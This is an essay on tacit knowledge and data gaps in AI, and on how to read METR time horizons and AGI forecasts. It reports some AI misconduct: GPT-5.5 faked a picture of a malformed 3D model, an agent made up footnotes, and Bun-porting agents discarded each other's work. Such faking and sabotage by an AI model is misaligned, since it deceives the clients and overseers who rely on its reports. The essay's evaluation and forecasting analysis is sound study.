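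The numbed woman did light the match, which weakens the argument a little. Dexterity without fingertip sensation is possible but slow, at least for someone who learned with that sensation and can still feel the rest of her hand. Teleoperators who watch through cameras and feel almost nothing can also make a robot fold a towel, so the pictures must contain enough information for that task. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who explains that towels tolerate errors of one to three centimetres and need little force. Buttoning a shirt leaves much less room for error than folding a towel.

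His argument also does not apply to a robot that collects its own touch data. A group at MIT led by Pulkit Agrawal has attached a touch-sensing robot hand to a glove, about ten centimetres from the wearer's own hand. The wearer's fingers move the robot's fingers and feel some of the force on their joints, while a computer records the movements and the contact. Brooks welcomes this work but considers it far from a full record of what a person feels. Touch is missing from today's large datasets, but engineers can record more of it if they build the sensors.

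### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Optimists expect robot models to improve with scale as language models did. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the arrival of capable humanoids "a few-years-away problem" in March 2025, according to Scientific American. Huang and Elon Musk, who both sell products that would benefit from such advances, expect humanoids to perform surgery or serve as butlers within a few years, according to The Robot Report.

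Companies have produced some evidence for this optimism. In April 2025 the start-up Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data. The company's model had also trained on web images and data from other kinds of robot, and it did better in new homes when it had trained on data from more homes. Another start-up, Generalist, reported later that year that its model's prediction errors fell steadily as the data grew, much as Chinchilla's scaling law describes for text. Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini Robotics models could transfer skills between robots with different bodies.

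If variety matters as much as the Physical Intelligence result suggests, Goldberg's count of hours may make the gap look wider than it is, because a robot could learn more from a few hours in each of many homes than from years in one. But the companies ran these tests themselves. A lower average error can also hide rare mistakes, as it can with text, so it doesn't show how often a robot finishes a chore. To measure that, outsiders would need to pick the homes, let the robots attempt whole chores, and count every time a person stepped in.

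Parcel sorting gives an idea of how reliable a home robot would need to be. Based on Ambi's figures, each of its machines sorts roughly 500 packages an hour, and Goldberg says the machines drop one a few times an hour. Three drops an hour would be a failure rate of 0.6%, which is good enough in a warehouse, where a worker picks up the parcel. If a robot cook were equally reliable and a dinner took 200 grasps, it would drop something during about 70% of dinners, and that could be a knife or a pan of hot oil.

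## Office work whose knowledge is not written down

A caterer's assistant can prepare a wedding quote entirely on a computer, using emails and spreadsheets that a machine can also open. Unlike a robot cook, which has to grip a wet glass, the machine doesn't need touch sensors for this work. If missing data still holds it back, that data must be something other than touch.

Suppose a couple asks a catering firm for "something simple" for 80 guests. The firm's spreadsheet shows a 10% discount for their venue, but not that the owner offered it after a fridge broke down and plans to end it this year. The couple will reject any menu without a hot dish, though they haven't said so. Only the van driver knows that the venue's oven is broken. A quote isn't finished until the owner has checked the delivery cost, a rule nobody wrote down because everyone in the office knows it. An assistant preparing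 the quote has to know why people made past decisions, what the client will accept, who knows what, and what counts as finished.

Some of this knowledge is tacit, such as a feel for which dishes belong on the same menu. Some is easier to state. The driver, for example, could explain the oven in a sentence if anyone asked. A machine may lack both kinds at first, but it can learn about the oven by asking.

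### Freelance projects with the instructions included

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the broadest test of paid computer work, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers have already completed, including floor plans, animated advertisements, jewellery designs and data analysis. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. The agent gets the brief and the input files, and has to deliver finished work. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

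The best agent at the launch in October 2025 passed six projects. By July 2026, the best agent passed 38, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

| System | Projects passed, out of 240 | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch) | 6 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% |
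| Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% |

The newest agents had more resources as well as better models. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the early agents could spend at most $30 on a project, while the three newest could spend $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The newest agents also had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. However, these results predate GPT-6 Astra, so the best systems may do better now.

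The early failures had little to do with unwritten knowledge. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' work, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%, with some work in several categories. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, a mistake it could have avoided without knowing the client's history. The freelancers had also supplied the briefs and files, and Mazeika and colleagues say this ensured that the agents had enough information to do the job.

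A professional still brings a sense of quality that the brief leaves out. Mazeika and colleagues first gave evaluators a checklist for each project, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards. They switched to an overall judgement, on which evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence of a shared standard, because nearly all the work failed. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of the work would also agree about 94% of the time.

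Comparisons between two agents are better evidence. Evaluators could prefer either agent's work or call it a tie, and they chose opposite winners 5.9% of the time, compared with 22% if they had answered at random. So the evaluators seem to share a sense of good work, even though the researchers couldn't reduce it to a checklist.

AI can't yet reliably judge whether such work is acceptable. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it accepted about as much of the older models' work as people did. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had made a malformed 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice. The center attributes the AI judge's errors mainly to its poor command of professional software, which is also a lack of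 skill rather than of information about the client.

The projects also leave out the parts of office work that depend most on unwritten knowledge, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded jobs that require talking to the client or working in a team. An agent could pass on all 240 projects without having to find out who has unwritten knowledge, such as the driver who knows about a broken oven. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on such self-contained tasks would not mean that AI could do a whole digital job.

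### Working code that maintainers would reject

The standard for changes to a software project is partly written down as automatic tests and partly in the heads of the maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two parts. For each task, METR ran the project's tests on one attempt by an AI agent. Its staff then read the code and judged whether a maintainer could accept it without substantial extra work, checking whether the main function worked and whether the agent had properly tested, documented and formatted its code.

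*METR Research Update*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes a study of 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. It reports that AI agents from early 2025 often wrote working code that nobody could easily use as it stood. One participant warned against taking the exact numbers seriously because the sample was so small.

METR later asked real maintainers to review AI solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified, instead of judging solutions itself. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code) reports that maintainers would turn down many solutions that pass the tests. In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human*, Simon Ritter of the software company Azul points out that the maintainers rarely objected that a change would break other users' code.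 He suspects that some projects have too few tests.

More tests would capture more of what maintainers want, but someone who already knows what the maintainers want has to write those tests. Many projects, however, publish formatting rules that a program can check, so an agent that gets the formatting wrong has usually failed to look up or apply a written rule. It is harder to look up whether a change suits the project's design, since that may depend on a discussion two maintainers had years ago.

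The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage. METR notes that they had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. Many newcomers learn a project's standards by having their work rejected. The tests don't measure everything maintainers care about, but a model might have learned some of the rest from a maintainer's first rejection.

### Forty comments on one article

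Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a small trial in which one of its researchers spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI to do each of three tasks from their own work. The AI's output fell short, and feedback didn't fix it.

In one task, Claude Code had to rebuild a website that lets visitors experiment with an economic model of more than 40 parameters. The site worked, but many of its predictions were far from the original's. In another task, ChatGPT Atlas had to copy a finished article, including its footnotes, from Google Docs to the newsletter service Substack. It copied the main text but made up the footnotes. Both agents had access to the relevant information, since Claude Code could read the paper that set out the model and the footnotes were in the Google Doc.

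The remaining task was to write a newsletter article about a survey of AI forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5 received the data and links to earlier articles as a guide to style. Its first draft had no graphs and left out some survey questions. The researcher gave two rounds of feedback, about forty comments in all. Claude fixed some problems but introduced others, and the researcher decided it would be easier to start from scratch. The explanations offered were weak data analysis, poor graphs and "insufficient context about my writing preferences".

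Forty comments are a lot of context for one article, but a new colleague would also apply them to the next ten. The trial stopped after one article, so it can't show whether Claude would have written a better second one with the comments in its notes. It also relied on one person's taste. The researcher gave AI an even chance of doing the website by late 2027, the copying by mid-2028, and the article by around the end of 2028, although the researcher found the article easier to do than the website.

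Epoch AI has since run larger trials on newer models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models tried 11 realistic tasks from the institute's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and could "not yet" automate that work. Hong (2026) also tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Two of those six lead the institute's index of AI capabilities, so the best benchmark scores did not guarantee acceptable work in this one office.

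### Two papers that the experts rejected

Researchers have to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can do this, using a method they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, so it couldn't look up the findings. The paper's authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's answer as they would a conference submission.

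They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about detecting distribution shift in models that work on tables of data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, with $3,000 to spend on running the model and a separate allowance for renting chips. The authors scored its papers 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

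The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults on rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. In a survey beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. People stepped in to repair a bug in the software that ran the agents, to extend the deadline by a day and to request a more readable draft.

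The agents' research judgement was much worse. Their first ideas resembled the authors' early ideas, but the agents tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked data and dropped them when the results were disappointing. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. With 110 hours left, it decided to argue that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, a co-author of the original paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

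In about fifteen rounds of self-review, a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance. It noticed many of the flaws that the human experts later criticised, but it listed the fatal ones alongside trivial ones. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, where a good researcher might have started again.

Knowing when to abandon an approach and start again is plausibly something that documents leave out. A published paper usually describes the approach that worked, with little about the ones that failed or why the researchers gave them up. Even a million papers therefore give a model few examples of good decisions to abandon a bad idea.

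That doesn't explain all the failures, because the agents also failed to act on information they had in writing. The instructions stated a page limit, and both papers exceeded it. One agent never used a paid review service it had been told to use. Both agents left more than half of the $3,000 unspent, though they could check the balance at any time.

A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted the question about tables while running in OpenAI's own software. It too produced an underpowered study with no new contribution, although it found a realistic dataset. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one.

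Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Several of the lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near. They couldn't test Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research. The study also had no human comparison. A capable researcher new to the subject might have written a poor paper in six days too, but would probably have kept to the page limit.

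### Half a million lines in eleven days

A much larger job went well in May 2026. Jarred Sumner moved Bun, a set of tools he created for running and building JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust, which rules out many of the memory errors that kept causing crashes. Bun has more than 22 million downloads a month, and it had 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner estimates that a small team would have needed a full year to rewrite it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did it in 11 days with an early version of Fable 5.

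Sumner began by talking to Claude for about three hours about how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a written guide. Other agents traced how long each piece of data has to stay in memory and recorded the answers in a second document. The Rust compiler requires this information, while in Zig the programmer keeps track of it. Sumner then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

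One agent translated each file, and two others looked for mistakes. At full scale, 64 agents worked in parallel and wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute. At first, none of the code ran. In further rounds, the agents fixed the errors reported by the Rust compiler, which turns the code into something a computer can run, and then worked through the test suite until the tests passed.

The agents porting Bun could use its existing code and tests to answer nearly every question that would have required unwritten knowledge in another job. An agent that didn't know what a function should do could read the Zig version. It didn't need to know why Sumner had designed it that way, because the port was meant to keep the design. The tests, which contained about a million checks, determined what was acceptable and when the work was finished. They were written in TypeScript, not Zig or Rust, so they could run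 on both the old and new versions.

Sumner supplied much of the rest. He had written the first version of Bun, so he knew what to put in the guide. For most of the 11 days, he watched the agents' output and corrected the process. About two minutes into the first full run, agents sharing one copy of the code began to hide and discard each other's unfinished work. Experienced programmers would know not to do that to a colleague. Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid the commands that caused this, and the agents continued working.

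Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so he has an interest in the story. But the new version is in real use. He says Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has run on it since June, and Willison (2026), an independent programmer, found a version of Bun newer than any official release in his own copy of Claude Code.

The port shows that the size of a task is no longer the obstacle, at least in programming. The Center for AI Safety similarly found that models doing freelance work were no less likely to succeed on projects that took people longer. It therefore doubts that METR's time horizons, which rate a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, fit such varied work. Bun's agents had a complete example of what to build, but the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to work out what a good answer would look like.

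### Nobody recorded it, or nobody passed it on?

One explanation for the failures is that the necessary knowledge isn't in any data, so training on records couldn't supply it. The evaluators' sense of professional quality and a researcher's sense of when to give up on an idea are good candidates for such knowledge.

The other explanation is that the machines started without this knowledge and could learn it at work, as new employees do. The caterer's assistant didn't know about the oven on her first day, but she asked, remembered the answer and noticed when the owner frowned at a quote.

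Sumner's port is some evidence that machines can use such knowledge once they have it. Three hours of conversation turned what he knew into a usable guide, and one new instruction stopped the agents from wrecking each other's work. But he knew what to tell them, and the compiler and tests caught much of what he left out. The forty comments on the newsletter article are evidence that telling a model isn't always enough. The agents' disregard for a page limit suggests a further problem, since they had the knowledge and didn't use it.

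None of these tests let a model work for the same people for months. Without continual learning, a model usually starts each project with no memory of the last one, unless someone saves its notes. The low scores therefore measure what a model can do with broad knowledge but no experience of the particular workplace, and they are weak evidence about what it could learn on the job.

An experiment could separate the explanations. A catering firm might give the same 100 quotes, spread over six months, to several copies of one model:

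- one gets only the client's request and the price list
- one can also search all the firm's emails, spreadsheets and old quotes
- one can search the same files, ask the staff questions and keep their corrections for later jobs
- one gets equally many answers and corrections, but from a different caterer.

Newly hired people would do the same jobs with the same files, questions and corrections. The owner would then grade the last 20 quotes without knowing who had prepared them.

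| Result on the last 20 quotes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The copy with only the firm's files matches the new employees | The knowledge was on file, and nobody had supplied it |
| Only the copy that learns from the firm's staff matches them | The knowledge was unrecorded, but a machine can learn it at work |
| The other caterer's corrections help just as much | The model lacked general skill at the trade, not knowledge of this firm |
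| The new employees improve and no copy does | The model can't yet learn or apply what people pick up from the same experience |

If the copy that learns from the staff catches up, the firm should also give that copy's notes to a fresh copy. If the fresh copy does equally well, the missing knowledge could have been written down. If it does worse, and the original copy learned by changing its weights, the original probably picked up some tacit knowledge without anyone writing it down.

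## What the arguments imply about when AI will match people

The arguments against human-level AI imply different dates because they concern different obstacles. A sound impossibility proof would rule out every date, but neither attempt at one has shown that machines can't match human behaviour. Missing data imply a delay that depends on how fast the data grow, and a missing method implies a delay of uncertain length. For example, if a caterer's AI system lacks only the firm's old emails, somebody can supply them the same day, but if nobody has recorded what it needs to know, it has to wait until people record it or until machines can learn on the job.

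### How long a data gap lasts

Suppose a machine needs *G* times as much data as exists, and the stock grows by a factor of *g* each year. The gap closes after

years = log *G* / log *g*.

Goldberg's figures for robots that handle objects imply a data gap of a factor of about 100,000. If the data tripled every year, closing the gap would take log 100,000 / log 3, or about 10.5 years.

This estimate assumes that growth stays constant, that robots need as much data as the largest models of text and images, and that an hour of new data is as useful for training as an hour of old data. Better learning methods would shorten the wait. If they halved the data requirement every year while growth continued at the same rate, the gap would shrink by a factor of six each year and close in about 6.4 years.

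Because the formula uses the logarithm of the gap, a large error in the gap's size changes the date only modestly. If robots needed a tenth as much data, the wait would fall from 10.5 years to 8.4. The growth rate matters more, since tenfold annual growth would cut the wait to five years. If nobody records how dough feels to a baker, that data doesn't grow, so *g* is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the formula gives no date.

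### Waiting for a missing method

More data may not help if machines lack a good enough way of learning from them. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, tries to estimate how long developers will take to find one. As in his essay on Moravec's paradox, he thinks that for most tasks developers lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, rather than computation or data.

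Evolution found such an algorithm using at most about 10⁴⁵ operations, a limit Erdil derives from physics. He estimates that developers have used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations so far, and assumes that each further tenfold increase is equally likely to bring the discovery. Going from 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁵ takes 15 tenfold increases. He expects three of them by the end of the decade, which gives a chance of 3/15, or 20%. He halves this in case the model is wrong, to get a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true chance is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

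This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that every tenfold increase in computation is equally likely to succeed. Someone who thought the search would need almost as much computation as evolution's upper limit would put the chance of success by 2030 close to zero. The calculation is mainly useful for showing how little anyone knows about when AI will match people.

### METR's time horizon

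Most forecasters prefer to extend a trend, and the best-known one is METR's time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system can complete with a given probability. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its staff time people on a set of tasks, run AI agents on the same tasks, and fit a curve, which one can write as

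*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon (the value of *t* at which the probability of success is one half), and β sets how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which the agent usually finishes much faster. The agent's chance of success is about even across such tasks overall, but it varies from one task to another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

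METR first found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though METR corrected a mistake in its method about five weeks later. Other recent estimates are closer to four months. In a year, the horizon would grow about 3-fold if it doubled every seven months, 8-fold at four months and 17-fold at 89 days.

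Multiplying an AI's time horizon by the same factor is harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The easy stretch doesn't fully explain the rapid progress, because the fastest growth came after it. According to figures in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), the horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, doubling about every six months. It then reached about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every three to four months.

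The 12-hour figure has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Even 5 hours would mean that the time horizon has doubled about every five months since o1. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks hard enough for the model to fail. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

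METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models are weaker at tasks requiring judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

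### What the trend assumes about the world

METR's older tasks are tidier than most work. Each comes with full instructions and a program that can score the result. Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, which criticizes METR's measure, cites METR's own acknowledgment that, among other differences, no task involves other agents and very few penalize mistakes. The people METR times are also new to each project, so its two-hour tasks are closer to two hours of work by a new freelancer than by an experienced employee.

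The trend may not depend on programming. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use, though with less robust data. Growth was similarly exponential, but the length of the horizons differed widely between fields.

Extending the trend line to tasks that take months also assumes that long tasks are hard in the same way as short ones. If an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of work, it has to halve that chance to double its horizon. Practice can keep halving it as long as most mistakes happen in common situations. But if the world has a long tail of rare situations, the remaining mistakes come from ever rarer ones, and each halving may take much more experience than the last. A caterer's supplier is unlikely to go bankrupt during a one-hour job, but may well do so over a year.

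One can also argue that beyond some length, tasks stop requiring new skills. A cook who can run a kitchen for a month can probably run it for two, so each doubling of the horizon might take less time than the one before. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months. If every doubling took four months, only ten would fit, which would take the horizon from 16 hours to about eight years of full-time work.

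Forecasts are very sensitive to what they assume about later doublings. The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, has a model that forecasts when AI will automate programming. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), this assumption alone could move the model's date from 2028 to 2049.

### Does the trend hold in real work?

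OpenAI's records of its own research provide a partial check. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could handle at these success rates more than doubled in seven months. That is at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. But OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to give the agents, and may have become better at picking ones the agents can do.

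Agents look much less capable when measured at 80% success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that at OpenAI, agents reach that rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after he allows for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. At Google, the limit is about nine minutes. When he extends the benchmark trend to current models, he gets task lengths 33 and 41 times as long.

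Some of this difference comes from how people time the tasks. Naam accepts that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. Allowing for that factor of ten leaves a three- or fourfold gap, which four-month doublings would close in about eight months. But he finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied. If that continues, the gap and the delay will both grow. Four months of data from one company is too little to show whether it will.

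### Fast and slow forecasts

The AI Futures Project's main milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

By August the group had added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that programmers work twice as fast with AI, and that the amount by which this speedup factor exceeds 1 doubles every five months. He expects an automated coder when the factor reaches 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. If the current factor is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the same calculation gives spring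 2030.

The group's methods, based on time horizons, this speed-up and company revenue, give similar dates, which Kokotajlo finds somewhat reassuring. That reassurance is limited because the same people chose the inputs for all the methods, and the group admits that its existing views may have influenced those choices. Its forecasts also assume that no government or company deliberately slows progress. Another member, Brendan, sees only a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

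Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has two questions about when general AI will arrive. In the first, a "weakly general" AI has to pass tests such as a conversation, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The second, stricter question also requires the system to assemble a model car, given a suitable robot body.

| Forecast or target | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
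| OpenAI's target, reported by The Indian Express | An AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment | March 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median in April 2026 | An automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| METR's simpler model | AI that does 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A general AI that can also assemble the model car | October 2032 |
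| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI that beats most top professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests. The institute asked both groups when most of its panel would agree that such an AI exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gives an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it does happen, a median date of 2050. For someone who held both views, the chance would be about 40% by 2050 and would not reach 50% until the late 2050s.

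Whether a definition includes physical work explains little of the spread in the table's dates. The definition with the latest dates excludes it, while the Metaculus question, which includes assembling a model car, has a much earlier date. Physical work matters far more to anyone who thinks AI must also cook or mend pipes before it matches people, since Brooks puts profitable, dexterous humanoid robots more than ten years away.

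The number of occupations probably explains more. An automated coder has to master only one, while the institute's AGI has to master every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Suppose there were 500 of these, and an AI had a 99% chance of meeting the standard in each. If the chances were independent, it would have less than a 1% chance of meeting the standard in all 500. In reality they would be closely linked, but a single occupation that was hard to automate could still delay the institute's date by years.

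Requiring reliability adds a further delay. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that reliable performance can't be inferred from a 50% success rate, and that METR has no figures for 95% or 99%. METR's curve allows a rough estimate. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about 16 hours at 50% success and about three hours at 80%. If the curve held at higher rates, the model would reach 95% on tasks of about half an hour and 99% on tasks of about four minutes. If horizons doubled every four months, success on 16-hour tasks would rise from 50% to 99% in about two and a half years. METR hasn't measured horizons at these higher rates, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result.

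These definitions explain only part of the disagreement, because forecasters also disagree about the trend on tidy tasks. The median expert on the institute's panel expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. METR reported three hours in May 2026, and even at the seven-month doubling time, AI would reach eight hours by early 2027.

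The newest forecasts are earlier still. Several people brought their dates forward in November, after METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi disagrees with the AI Futures Project's latest update and puts the chance that AI research will be fully automated in 2027 below 50%, though not far below.

### How well have such predictions done?

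In a 1965 book, Herbert Simon, who had helped write a program that proved theorems in logic, repeated his forecast that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. In 1985, machines still couldn't do most jobs. The dates of other bold forecasts haven't arrived yet. In 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI for 2029, based on an estimate of the brain's computing power and the falling price of chips.

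Sceptics have also been badly wrong. In 2022 LeCun said that a model trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody writes such things down. Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. Erdil gives an older example from economics, in which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne wrote in 2013 that what computers can do depends on programmers' ability to write rules for every contingency. Machine learning soon proved them wrong.

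Erdil concludes that extending current trends works fairly well for tasks AI can already do to some extent, but misses abilities AI doesn't yet have. Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do left out programming, mathematics and image generation.

Experts have repeatedly underestimated progress on tests too. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that superforecasters in its 2022 tournament gave only a 2.3% chance to the gold-medal performance that AI achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. In spring 2026, the institute's newer panel expected the 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to between 3 and 4 hours by the end of the year. METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

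People close to the measurements have made the same mistake. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called her software forecasts much too conservative, although she didn't take the latest measurement literally. According to thezvi, METR's staff also hadn't expected the acceleration they found at Anthropic.

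*AI 2027* erred slightly in the other direction. Its own team estimated in August that the world had moved at 70–90% of the speed in the scenario.

Forecasters' errors depend partly on what they are predicting. They have mostly expected AI to take longer than it did to do well on tests with clear answers, but Simon was far too early in predicting when machines would be able to do human work as a whole. Although this record doesn't favour any particular date for AI matching people, it is a reason to expect AI to do well on the next test sooner than a panel predicts, and to doubt that a high score will soon lead to the automation of whole jobs.

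These lessons rest on a biased sample, because people remember and publicise surprises. The 2022 tournament asked 172 questions, so if forecasters had correctly given one outcome in each a 2.3% chance, about four of those outcomes would still have happened. Repeated errors in the same direction are better evidence of bias than one surprising result. The failures of early predictions of human-level AI are also weak evidence, because until such a system exists, every predicted arrival date that has passed must have been wrong, even if the system arrives next year.

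*A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* describes a group of forecasters who moved their dates earlier during 2023 and 2024, and mostly later during 2025. All those who revised their dates between January and April 2026 moved them earlier again. Technical skill doesn't guarantee a better forecast either. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that a specialist in one kind of algorithm may be a poor judge of trends across the field. Given this record, a wide range of dates is much easier to defend than a single year. thezvi concludes from this uncertainty that a plan is bad if it works only when superintelligence arrives in 2027, or only when it doesn't.
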